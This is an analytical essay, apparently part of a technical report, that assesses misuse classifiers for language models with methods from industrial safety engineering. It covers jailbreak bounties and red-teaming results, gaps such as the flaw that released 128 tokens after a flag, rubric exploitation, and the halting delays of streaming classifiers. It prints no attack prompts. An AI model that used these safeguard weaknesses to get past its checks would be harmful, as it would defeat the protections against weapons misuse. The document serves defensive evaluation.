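A defender of credits can also argue that serious misuse takes many successful steps, so a classifier that blocks only some of them could still prevent most harm. Sharma and colleagues model this in an appendix as a scientific process with N steps, all of which must succeed. In their model, an attacker completes a step 95% of the time with as much detail as an unguarded model would give, 50% of the time with half that detail, and 5% of the time with less than half.

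They based the attacker on their best red-teamer, who had answered six of the ten questions in full detail. At each step, the attacker therefore has a 60% chance of a detailed answer and a 40% chance of a partial one:

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

The classifier lowers the chance of completing one step from 95% to 77%, a reduction factor of only 1.23. Over N steps the factor is (0.95 / 0.77)ᴺ, which grows exponentially with N.

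| Steps | Success without classifiers | Success with classifiers | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 77% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 60% | 7.3% | 8.2 |
| 20 | 36% | 0.54% | 67 |
| 50 | 7.7% | 0.0002% | about 36,000 |

For 50 steps, Sharma and colleagues report a median reduction factor of 100,000 from random samples of the model, which agrees with the direct calculation of 36,000 to the nearest power of ten. A plant engineer would place a factor of 36,000 in safety integrity level 4, even though the safeguard that produces it gives the attacker a full answer more often than not.

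Nearly all of this reduction depends on the assumption that steps are independent. Success might instead depend on having one good jailbreak, so that the attacker's method has a 60% chance of working in full on every step and a 40% chance of giving partial answers on every step. The attacker would then complete the process about 0.6 × 0.95⁵⁰ of the time, or 4.6%, and the reduction factor would be 1.7. Even a 1% chance that the attacker holds a universal jailbreak limits the factor to at most 100, however many steps the process has.

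In the model, the attacker also gets only one try per step. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real novices could recover from some errors by asking further questions. If the attacker can notice a failed step and repeat it once, with fresh help, the factor for 50 steps falls from 36,000 to about 13, and with three tries in all it falls to 1.8. How far this applies depends on the process. A programmer can rerun a failed script in seconds, whereas a failed cell culture may set the work back by weeks and give little sign of what went wrong.

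The assumption that all steps are equally difficult matters less than one might expect, and relaxing it can favour either side. If half the steps always yield full answers and the other half do so only 20% of the time, the average is still 60%, but the hard steps reduce the attacker's chance of finishing by a factor of four. The bounty questions varied widely in difficulty. At the half-detail threshold, one was answered in only four reports and another in more than thirty. But much of any laboratory process is ordinary technique that a classifier should not block. If the classifier affects only 10 of the 50 steps, the reduction factor is 8.2, the same as for a ten-step process.

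Sharma and colleagues call the model illustrative, and they chose some inputs cautiously. They based the attacker on the best of more than a hundred people, who were told which answers passed. But a cautious choice of 60% cannot make up for an error in the model's structure, where changing one assumption moves the result by four orders of magnitude. The model supports counting campaigns instead of queries, but it does not justify entering 36,000 in a risk account.

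OpenAI makes the same argument in words in its GPT-5.6 system card. It states that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards place barriers along the chain. In biology, it is less worried about one bad answer than about repeated troubleshooting, which refusals and account bans would interrupt. In cybersecurity, it expects an attack to take dozens to hundreds of turns, and says the attacker's effort rises exponentially if each turn requires a separate jailbreak. An attacker with a universal jailbreak would not need a separate one for each turn.

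OpenAI tested the condition on CyberGym, a benchmark of software vulnerability tasks. With the best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated red-teaming and blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it completed without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it completed 10.0%, a reduction factor of about 8 per task. Even a low rate of blocking could have this effect in long tasks. If every task took 200 turns and any block ended it, a safeguard that independently blocked about 1% of turns would be enough.

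After further mitigations, the same jailbreak completed no tasks. Neither the 8 nor the later zero is a general probability of failure on demand (PFD), since both describe one attack, and AISI expected more testing to find similar jailbreaks. The chain argument is most convincing when a block also has a lasting consequence for the attacker, such as losing an account, because he then can't simply resume at the step where he stopped.

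### Grading a harmful answer

Refusals are usually easy to recognise, but when an answer is partial, someone must decide how much harmful detail makes it a failure. In the bounty programme, Sharma and colleagues had helpful-only models answer each question, then used those answers to write a rubric listing the key information an answer would likely contain. Another language model awarded points for each item it found in a participant's answer. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average for the helpful-only answers.

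Changing the threshold for a failure changes the failure count even if the classifiers stay the same. In the bounty, nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions at half detail, but none answered more than five at full detail. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it answered all ten at half detail, so a lower threshold could have made some of those nine reports count as universal. Sharma and colleagues used another threshold for a later automated test, where an answer had to cover at least a quarter of the topics in the helpful-only answers, including two distinct harmful topics. Failure rates from the two tests are therefore not comparable, even though they come from the same paper.

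An answer that earns half the points may not give an attacker half the help. It may be nearly worthless to a novice if the missing half includes the one detail he couldn't find elsewhere, but almost as useful as a full answer if the missing half is textbook material. Littlewood and colleagues anticipated this problem, suggesting that analysts might have to track the attacker's reward as it builds up, because counting breaches treats them all as equal.

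The participants also learned to exploit the rubric. Some of the highest-scoring reports gained points through very long answers full of technical but tangential material, and Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these were much less useful than their scores suggest. This would make the measured failure rate too high. The payment rule may have had the opposite effect. Participants could earn their money with half the detail and had little reason to look for attacks that would obtain the rest, so the full-detail results could understate what they might have achieved.

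Cybersecurity allows a more direct measurement because a program can check whether an attack on a test system works. For the CyberGym result, nobody had to judge how detailed an answer was. Testing a biological protocol this way would require a laboratory, and nobody can responsibly run that experiment for the most dangerous pathogens. Risk accounts in biology will therefore probably keep depending on rubrics and experts who read the answers.

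## Estimating failure rates from red-teaming and bounties

Once graders have decided what counts as a harmful answer, a developer can invite people to attack the classifier and count how many succeed. If nobody succeeds, the observed failure rate is zero and the credit would be infinite, so an analyst needs to work out how high the true rate could be if the attackers were merely unlucky.

### Bounds from few or no successes

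Suppose that n attempts are independent and that each succeeds with the same probability p. The chance that they all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The analyst rejects any p that would give this result less than a 5% chance, and the largest value left is the upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound has 95% confidence, so an analyst who applied the rule to many tests would set the bound below the true p at most one time in twenty. The bound is not an estimate of p, which may be far smaller.

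By the same rule, it takes about 30 failed attacks to support a PFD of 0.1, about 300 for 0.01 and about 3,000 for 0.001. IEC 61508 has an annex on this kind of reasoning for software, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the annex is informative, not required.

If k attempts succeed, the exact binomial bound is the value of p at which the chance of k or fewer successes is 5%. For small p, it is about 3/n after no successes, 4.7/n after one and 9.2/n after four. A first success therefore raises the bound by a little over half, which is less than people tend to expect.

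Where the record is in hours, the analyst can assume that successes arrive at a constant rate λ per hour (a Poisson process). The chance of no success in T hours is then e^(−λT), and the upper bound on λ is 3/T. An attacker who works for h hours succeeds at least once with probability

1 − e^(−λh)

### Anthropic's first bounty

Sharma and colleagues received about 800 applications for their first bounty programme. They had Claude 3 Opus score the applicants' answers for effort, skill and ethics, and invited 405 people, most of whom had jailbroken language models before. About 183 were active, which meant sending at least 15 queries and being blocked at least three times. Participants filed 113 reports over two months. The researchers excluded 28 that were not applicable, attacked the wrong domain or were later resubmitted, and found no universal jailbreak in the remaining 85.

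Sharma and colleagues estimated the participants' hours from usage logs, since nobody had recorded them directly. They divided the logs into periods of equal length and counted every period with a query in it as working time. They picked the length that best matched the hours 69 participants had reported in a survey. This gave 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. People may overstate their own hours, so the true figure could be lower.

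The rule of three gives a different bound for each way of counting the same clean result.

| Unit | Number | Upper bound on the rate of universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Person invited | 405 | 0.7% |
| Active participant | 183 | 1.6% |
| Report retained | 85 | 3.5% |
| Hour of work | 4,720 | 0.00064 per hour |

The 1.6% bound applies to someone who works for about 26 hours, the average in the programme. It would allow a credit of about 60 if every attacker would have succeeded without the classifier. For someone who works for 1,000 hours, roughly half a year of full-time effort, the hourly bound allows a chance of success as high as 47%, which reduces the credit to about 2. Because the hours worked in the programme are uncertain, that 47% could be anywhere between 33% and 60%. The true chance of success could be close to zero, but the bounty results aren't enough to establish that.

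The count of zero is also open to dispute. Sharma and colleagues excluded the one apparent universal jailbreak that depended on text released after a flag. That is reasonable for measuring how good the classifiers are, but wrong for assigning credit, because the actuator is part of the safeguard. Counting it as a success raises the bound to 2.6% per participant, and to 63% for an attacker with 1,000 hours.

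Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, since a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would still reveal concerning gaps. If the nine reports that answered more than six questions at half detail had counted, the rate would have been about 11% of reports instead of zero. Sharma and colleagues chose the high bar because they think a novice needs help with nearly every step. If that is wrong, the zero is not the failure rate that a risk account needs.

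### How much the prior matters

The rule of three ignores anything the analyst knew before the test. A Bayesian estimate starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of p, and updates it with the results. A common choice is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). After k successes in n attempts, the updated mean is

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

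Here are three invented analysts, who all learn that none of 183 participants succeeded.

| Prior | Mean before | Mean after | 95% upper limit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 (every rate equally likely) | 50% | 0.54% | 1.6% |
| a = 2, b = 18 (pessimistic) | 10% | 0.99% | 2.3% |
| a = 0.1, b = 9.9 (optimistic) | 1% | 0.05% | 0.3% |

The optimist's mean would justify a credit of about 1,900 and the pessimist's a credit of about 100. So 183 clean trials do not settle the PFD even to the nearest power of ten, which earlier seemed precise enough. The analyst who began with every rate equally likely should also take less comfort from her 0.54% estimate, because on her own assumptions the chance that another 183 similar participants would all fail is 184/367, or 50%.

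Conservative Bayesian inference was developed for assessors who can't defend a whole prior. The assessor commits to one belief and then takes whichever prior agrees with it and gives the worst result. Suppose she is willing to say only that p is exactly zero with probability θ. The worst prior puts all the remaining probability on a single value of p, and her expected failure rate after n clean attempts is

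(1 − θ) p (1 − p)ⁿ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

She chooses the p that maximizes this. For 183 clean attempts, the answer is about 0.15% if θ is 50%, 0.6% if θ is 10%, and 1.4% if θ is 1%. If θ is zero, the formula gives no useful limit. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, a thesis on such methods, suggests that very conservative results can still be used to warn engineers and regulators about claims based on looser reasoning.

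A shutdown program could conceivably be perfect, because it may have only a few inputs and a short specification. But testers keep finding universal jailbreaks for misuse classifiers, so it is hard to see what would justify much belief that one is perfect. The assessor could instead commit to a weaker belief, such as 80% confidence that p is below 0.001, but she would need a basis for it other than the bounty.

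### Lessons from testing safety-critical software

Engineers who assess aircraft and reactor software met these problems decades ago. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Running one copy until it failed would take about 10 billion hours, or over a million years, and running 10,000 copies side by side would still take 114 years. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels of reliability one can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

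A misuse classifier can be worth crediting even if its failure rate is far higher than one in a billion. Butler and Finelli also point out that a system that is rarely called on is far easier to assess if each test is quick. If the system is called on once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops from over a million years to 16 days. Serious misuse attempts in a domain such as biological weapons are presumably rare, and a test takes seconds, so an automated test could run 3,000 attempts in an afternoon. Someone still has to judge whether each answer was harmful, and Butler and Finelli warn that this checking can take longer than the test itself.

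Anthropic has run a test of this size. Sharma and colleagues generated thousands of synthetic jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons and kept only those that worked on a helpful-only model, so each was a genuine demand in the sense used here. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with classifiers, a reduction by a factor of about 20. Sampling error on the 4.4% is about half a percentage point, but there is more doubt about whether the attempts resemble those of real attackers.

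Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, held that tests can predict reliability only if the test cases are statistically representative of the inputs in use. Engineers had no way to convert a reliability measured in one environment into a figure for another. Representative test cases are hard to produce even when the inputs come from an aircraft, and attackers have no stable set of inputs to represent.

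A developer who tries to get round the problem by fixing every jailbreak that testers find will tend to see diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose programmers fixed failures this way. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to meet the most easily triggered faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them removes less risk. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so jailbreak attempts that failed against the old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

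### The public demonstration of February 2025

After the bounty, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers against chemical weapons content. The demonstration ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and had eight questions, or levels. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. According to a graph caption, 339 is the number of people who passed the first level, so the count may exclude those who tried and failed it.

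Four participants passed all eight levels. One of them, a team of two, used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic called borderline. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000.

One universal jailbreak among 339 participants is a rate of 0.3%, with an upper bound of 1.4%. Over 3,700 hours, it is a rate of 0.00027 per hour. An attacker with 1,000 hours would then have a 24% chance of finding one, or 72% at the upper bound of the hourly rate. Only the demonstration produced a universal jailbreak, but its result is statistically hard to tell apart from the bounty's. If both systems had the same hourly rate, a single universal jailbreak would have turned up in the demonstration rather than the bounty 44% of the time.

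Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people did on the sixth and seventh. If people worked equally hard every day and succeeded at a constant rate, the chance that all four successes would fall in the last two days would be (2/7)⁴, or less than 1%. An analyst who used only the first five days of data would have calculated an upper bound on the success rate of about 0.0011 per hour. Over the next two days, the actual rate was about 0.0038 per hour.

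This could be because the eight levels take time to work through and Anthropic announced cash prizes only on the third day. But real attackers also need time to learn, so their success rate per hour should rise, at least at first. The formula 1 − e^(−λh) assumes that this rate is constant, so it will tend to underestimate the chance that a long attack succeeds when an analyst extrapolates from a short test.

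Anthropic gives two reasons why the demonstration was easier than real misuse. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in practice it could have investigated users who kept triggering them. Both points are fair and would lower the true rate, but Anthropic gives no number for either that an analyst could use as a correction.

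### Comparing four generations of classifier

Cunningham and colleagues used similar bounties to compare four systems. They counted high-risk vulnerabilities, which they defined as attacks that get answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. They divided the count by the number of red-teaming queries because the campaigns differed in size. They excluded users who had 5% or fewer of their queries blocked by the classifiers, since those users may have been using the free access for something other than red-teaming.

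The intervals in this table are exact 95% Poisson intervals calculated from the published counts.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Probe followed by classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

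The rate falls by almost three quarters from the top of the table to the bottom, but the intervals overlap heavily. If the oldest and newest systems were equally vulnerable, each of the 14 vulnerabilities found in them would have had a 22% chance of appearing in the newest system's campaign, because that campaign received 22% of their combined queries. The chance that one or none would appear there is about 15%. This is weak evidence of an improvement and far too little to establish a fourfold one.

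The three newer systems look better when pooled. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and the same calculation against the older system's 13 gives a probability of about 4.5%. Grouping them makes some sense because all three judge the answer together with the prompt. But choosing a grouping after seeing the results makes the 4.5% somewhat weaker evidence of a difference. The Poisson calculation also overstates the evidence by treating queries as independent, when one person may send thousands of related queries and then file several reports.

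Cunningham and colleagues also changed the campaigns for the two newest systems. They replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their grading rubrics, and raised the top prize to $35,000, with more of the money going to the most universal attacks. They found that the samples improved submissions. Most of these changes should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, so the newer systems may be better than the table suggests, unless the replacement questions were harder.

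For universal jailbreaks, the counts are smaller still. Participants found four in the oldest system, after a self-reported average of 27 hours, that each answered all eight questions at half detail. They found one in the exchange classifier after 100 hours, and none in the probe system after only about 1,736 hours. For the probe system, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.0017 per hour, which means an attacker with 1,000 hours could have up to an 82% chance of finding one. The same bound was 47% for the prototype in the first bounty, an impractical design that refused 44% of ordinary traffic. The probe system's bound is higher only because people attacked it for less time.

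### Who takes part

In the bounty for the two-stage cascade, no participant found a jailbreak that got the system to answer all the questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. By the rule of three, zero such successes in 569,000 queries implies a rate below about 5 per million. Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

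The bound still holds for people like the bounty's participants, working as they did, but the experts were different people with different tools. A risk account that had applied the bound to all attackers would have been badly wrong about the ones who matter most. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many experts there were or how long they worked, so nobody outside Anthropic can calculate a rate for them. They thank the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI, among others, for attacking versions of their system.

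A bounty can have many participants but few skilled ones. If, to take an invented number, only ten of the 183 active participants in the first bounty were as capable as a serious attacker, the clean result would be weak evidence about serious attackers, because ten failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 26%. Adding participants of ordinary skill would lower the overall bound but leave the 26% bound for serious attackers unchanged.

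In *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, Bertolino and Strigini define a program's testability as the probability that it will fail under test if it contains at least one fault. For a bounty, the equivalent is the probability that participants find a universal jailbreak if one exists. To use invented numbers again, if an analyst is 90% sure that one exists and the bounty would find it 95% of the time, a clean result lowers her belief to 31%. If the bounty would find it only half the time, her belief drops only to 82%. Universal jailbreaks existed for the two-stage cascade, and a bounty of more than half a million queries missed them, so a testability near 95% would be hard to defend.

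Money probably also affects testability. Sharma and colleagues paid out $95,000 in the first programme, including almost $3,000 for survey answers. That is about $20 an hour over 4,720 hours, and most participants can't have expected even that much. A skilled person could reasonably spend the time on other work, and someone who already had a universal jailbreak might prefer to keep it. Larger prizes would help motivate ordinary professionals, but would do less to reproduce the patience of an attacker whose motive isn't money.

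OpenAI has also run biology bounties for ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, in which participants work under non-disclosure agreements. There are good reasons to keep a working jailbreak secret, but these agreements mean that an outside analyst cannot treat the absence of public reports as zero successes. To apply any of the formulas above, the analyst would need the sponsor to publish how many people took part, how long they worked and how many succeeded. Publishing these figures would not help an attacker.

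### Forecasting rare failures

A bounty result throws away information, because it treats an attack that nearly worked in the same way as one that was hopeless. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to recover some of it. A language model's answers vary from one run to the next, so a prompt that usually gets a refusal may get a harmful answer one time in ten thousand. They call this the prompt's elicitation probability, p, and convert it to a score:

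ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then in the extreme tail

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

for some constants a and b. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to estimate the worst prompt in a much larger set.

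To test the method, a helpful-only model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The rule of three does much worse here. If none of 900 prompts succeeds, it allows a success rate of up to 1 in 300, or 300 successes among 90,000 prompts.

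LOPA requires accuracy only to within about a factor of ten, so the result is encouraging. However, Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as later prompts and that attackers do not adapt. They also tested language models without separate classifiers. A developer could perhaps extend the method by recording how close each failed attack came to the classifier's threshold, but this would still forecast only attacks of the same kind, not the invention of a new kind.

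*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a few attempts on each harmful question to estimate how many questions would succeed at least once in many more attempts. It assumes that each question has its own chance of success per attempt and that these chances follow a beta distribution. If every question has a 1% chance per attempt, 63% of them succeed within 100 attempts. If the average is still 1% but the chances follow the optimist's distribution from earlier (a = 0.1, b = 9.9), only 22% do, because most questions almost never succeed while a few succeed quickly. Because of this spread, an analyst can't predict the result of repeated attempts from the average success rate per query alone.

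### Measuring effort in computation

Hours are a poor measure of effort when attackers use automated tools, as the experts did against the two-stage cascade. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the arithmetic operations an attack uses. It plots the share of harmful requests that succeed at each level of computation and records how much computation it takes to reach 50%. This is close to the proposal to measure security by the effort an attack takes, with a unit that anyone can count.

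One study tested ten open models with three types of attack, allowing at most ten queries per request. Against the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, two of the attacks had similar success rates, 94% and 97%, but one needed 70% more computation than the other to reach the halfway point. The third succeeded 73% of the time and needed about 17 times as much computation as the least demanding attack. Success rates alone would make the first two attacks look equivalent and would not show how unattractive the third is to an attacker who could use one of the others.

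Their results also show that a safeguard does not necessarily raise the cost of every attack. A version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training made two of the attacks more expensive, but the third reached 50% within its ten queries only against the safety-trained version, not the ordinary one. A developer who tested only one type of attack could therefore have reported either a gain or a loss. Within a single model, the cost varied by up to about a factor of five between categories of harm, so an estimate for fraud may be a poor guide to the cost for weapons.

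None of these models had more than 8 billion parameters or a separate classifier to guard it, so the absolute amounts of computation can't be carried over to Claude or GPT-5.6. Even the most computationally demanding attack took only one to three minutes of a single graphics processor's time per harmful request. Computation may not be the main constraint on attacking a commercial service, because an attacker can rent it easily but needs the developer's own system to answer each trial prompt, and loses access if the developer closes the account. A curve for a guarded system would have to include the cost of replacing accounts, which depends on how quickly the developer notices the attack.

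## Stopping a harmful answer in time

An output classifier works while the main model is still writing, so it can correctly recognise a harmful answer but act too late. An input classifier avoids this by deciding before the answer begins. Sharma and colleagues tested a sample of bounty prompts and found that 2% succeeded against the input classifier alone, and 0.5% succeeded when the output classifier was added. Only this fourfold reduction depended on stopping answers in time. Exchange classifiers and activation probes depend more on stopping answers in time, because part of their purpose is to catch attacks that look harmless until the answer begins.

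### Process safety time

*Process Safety Time*, from the industrial equipment users' association EEMUA, follows IEC 61508 in defining process safety time as the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. The safety system should be fast enough under worst-case conditions, not just on average.

Some of this time passes before a shutdown can detect anything. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from a refining trade magazine, divides it into the time the process takes to drift to the trip point and the time that then remains for the safety function to respond. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, starts the clock at the trip point, since the moment of the original fault may be impossible to determine. (SIF is short for safety instrumented function.) His requirement is

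RT_sensor + RT_logic + RT_final element < PST − PTD

Each RT is a response time, PST is the process safety time, and PTD allows for a late trip if the trip setting is slightly off. The engineer uses the response times expected at the end of the equipment's service life, because valves stick and sensors foul as they age.

A common rule of thumb is that the whole response should take less than half the process safety time. Dearden finds this somewhat arbitrary. It allows the response time to double over a ten-year life, or grow about 7% a year, whereas he suggests 0.5% a year for logic and electrical parts. Classifiers need a margin too because, although they don't foul, they can slow down when servers are busy or when a developer installs a larger model.

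### The counterpart for text

For an answer, it makes sense to measure the time available to a safeguard in tokens instead of seconds. This is the number of tokens from the first harmful one to the point where the answer becomes useful to an attacker. The safeguard is in time if the stream halts before the user has received the answer up to that point.

The point by which a classifier must stop a harmful answer is hard to locate. An expert who lacks one figure may need only a dozen tokens, while a novice may need several pages, so the same classifier can stop an answer in time for the novice but too late for the expert. The rubrics in Anthropic's bounties don't help much, because they apply only to the finished answer and don't record where the useful part began.

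A harmful answer is easier to stop in time than a reactor accident, for two reasons. The developer can delay tokens before they reach the user, whereas a reactor's operator cannot delay a rise in pressure. A classifier can also predict that an answer will become harmful and stop it before the first harmful token, although its predictions will sometimes be wrong.

### Scoring an unfinished answer

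Such a classifier is hard to train because the labels usually apply to whole answers. A harmful answer may open with two paragraphs of ordinary chemistry, and its label does not show where the harm begins.

Sharma and colleagues added a layer to a language model to produce a logit z at every token. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the logit into a probability that the complete answer is harmful. Their system could not reverse a decision to stop, so stopping depends on the highest probability so far, which they call the cumulative maximum. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.6, the system stops the answer at the second token, regardless of the later 0.2.

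Training on the maximum from the start can be unstable, because each example then corrects the classifier only at its highest-scoring token. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained on a blend:

p_t = (1 − ω) σ(z_t) + ω max(σ(z_1), …, σ(z_t))

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. At first every token contributes to the training signal, and by the end training matches how the system will work.

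Cunningham and colleagues also smoothed their activation probes' scores. During training, they averaged the logits over the last 16 tokens. When running the trained probes, they switched to an exponential moving average, which blends each new logit into a running value, so the server stores one number instead of 16.

Smoothing delays detection. Suppose the logit is −4 on every harmless token and jumps to 4 when the harm begins, with a threshold of 0. The 16-token average first exceeds the threshold at the ninth harmful token, while an unsmoothed score would exceed it at the first. But smoothing also makes false stops less likely, because a single outlier token in a harmless answer would need a logit above 60 to stop it.

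Their other change was to the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Imagine two answers that share a harmless opening, after which only one turns harmful. An ordinary loss pushes the score on the shared opening towards 50%, which is a fair bet about how the answer will end but a poor description of the text so far. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted the penalty at each token by

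w_t = e^(z̄_t) / Σ e^(z̄_s)

where z̄ is the smoothed logit and the sum covers all the tokens they score. If three tokens have smoothed logits of −4, 0 and 4 (invented values), their weights are 0.03%, 1.8% and 98.2%. In a harmful answer, the probe can then call the opening harmless at almost no cost. In a harmless answer, the same weights put nearly the whole penalty on the confident false alarm. On recorded jailbreaks, smoothing and weighting each lowered the attack success rate, and the two together lowered it most, to about 1.4%.

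### Early halts and false alarms

A streaming classifier has to judge text without knowing how it will continue. According to *FreoStream* (2026), a paper on one such classifier, this makes streaming classifiers refuse sensitive but benign content too often and weakens them against jailbreaks.

The simplest adjustment is to wait for more evidence. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a monitor that stops an answer only after k harmful tokens. Raising k reduces false alarms, but the monitor then misses more harmful answers and releases more text before stopping the ones it catches. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to require several tokens that consistently support a harmful verdict, because older probes often reacted to a single sensitive term in a benign context. With false alarms fixed at 1%,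 their probes caught 35.55% more harmful cases than strong streaming baselines. This gain is relative, so if a baseline caught a hypothetical 60% of harmful cases, the new probe would catch about 81%.

For *NExT-Guard* (2026), human annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 responses, and two existing streaming guards, Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and SCM-7B, tended to intervene before it. The paper attributes this to the guards overreacting to keywords. If so, their early stops are not a reliable safety margin, because the same tendency will also stop harmless answers and offers little protection when an attacker avoids the keywords.

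Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ADTGuard*, tried to infer where the harm begins. In the first round of training, every token of a harmful answer has a target of 1. In later rounds the target for token t is

q_t = β + (1 − β) c_t

where c_t is the share of the classifier's own rise in score that had occurred by token t in the previous round. They lower β from 1 to 0 over the first four of five rounds, so the opening tokens gradually stop counting as harmful.

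On one benchmark this reduced false alarms from 137 to 38, but missed harmful answers rose from 10 to 31. Wei and colleagues' main measure, the F1 score, still improved from 87.7 to 93.6 because it combines both kinds of error. The published figures imply about 533 harmful responses in the test, so the miss rate rose from 1.9% to 5.8% and the risk reduction factor fell from 53 to 17. A lower threshold would presumably recover some of the misses. But a developer who chose a classifier by its F1 score could end up with about a third of the risk reduction credit they could have had.

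### An illustration with speed, batches and delay

Engineers can estimate how much harmful text reaches the user from five quantities. Let k be the number of harmful tokens the classifier needs before its score passes the threshold, b the number of tokens it checks in one batch, v the main model's speed, c the time for one check and s the time needed to halt the stream. If tokens reach the user as soon as the model produces them, the worst case is

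n = k + (b − 1) + v(c + s)

The middle term covers the case where the decisive token comes first in its batch and isn't checked until the rest arrive. All the numbers in the table are invented. They are based on a k of 9, as in the smoothing example, a check time of 0.05 seconds, and an answer that becomes useful 60 tokens after the harm begins.

| Case | Speed (tokens per second) | Batch size | Halting delay | Harmful tokens released |
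|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 | 16 | 0.1 s | 36 |
| Smaller batches | 80 | 4 | 0.1 s | 24 |
| Faster main model | 320 | 16 | 0.1 s | 72 |
| Slow halt | 80 | 16 | 1.5 s | 148 |

The baseline stops the answer in time but would fail the 50% rule, which allows 30 tokens. Smaller batches satisfy the rule. In the third row, the safeguard fails because the main model became faster. The last row fails by the widest margin. The classifier is unchanged in both of these rows.

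### The 128-token flaw

Something like the last row happened in Anthropic's first bounty, when an error released up to 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, after a flag. With that many extra tokens, the stop would come too late in every case in the table, however quickly the flag came. An apparent universal jailbreak depended on this error. The classifier had judged the content correctly, but the system was slow to stop the output, like a plant valve that closes late.

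Testing the classifier on saved transcripts would not have revealed the flaw, because the classifier had flagged every one of those answers. Sharma and colleagues concluded that red-teamers should attack the deployment infrastructure as well as the classifiers.

Published accuracy figures also often fail to reflect when the classifier flagged an answer. Cunningham and colleagues graded the harmfulness of the whole answer in their tests on recorded jailbreaks, but counted the attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point. They acknowledge that this may understate attack success. The 1.4% attack success rate for their best probe therefore leaves out any answers that it flagged too late. Wei and colleagues' streaming score also counts a flag on the last token the same as a flag on the first.

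An analyst who wants to credit the safeguard has to include every stage of the loop:

PFD = 1 − P(flag) × P(flag in time) × P(halt works)

Each probability assumes that the previous stage succeeded. Suppose a classifier flags 98% of harmful answers, 95% of those flags come early enough and the halt works 99.9% of the time. The PFD is then about 7% and the credit is 14. The same analyst would have claimed 50 from the classifier's accuracy alone. (These figures are invented too.)

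### Holding the answer back

The surest way to avoid a late halt is to withhold the whole answer until the classifier has checked it. But the wait is unpleasant when the answer is long. At 80 tokens per second, a 1,000-token answer would take more than 12 seconds to appear, and Sharma and colleagues list a quick first token among the requirements for a practical system.

A rolling delay makes the user wait much less. In the baseline case above, a system that always withheld the latest 36 tokens would release no harmful text, and the user would wait an extra 0.45 seconds at the start. The answer would then appear at normal speed.

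In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a guard that checks an answer one sentence at a time. The system hides each sentence until the guard has checked it, while the main model writes the next one. They estimated the delay by replaying recorded answers, which averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks. Each check took 36 milliseconds on average. Pausing the main model for every check would add 576 milliseconds to an answer. Overlapping the checks with the writing adds only 36 milliseconds at speeds from 20 to 160 tokens per second, because the user waits only for the final check. At 320 tokens per second, the model writes sentences faster than the guard can check them, and the added delay rises to about 100 milliseconds.

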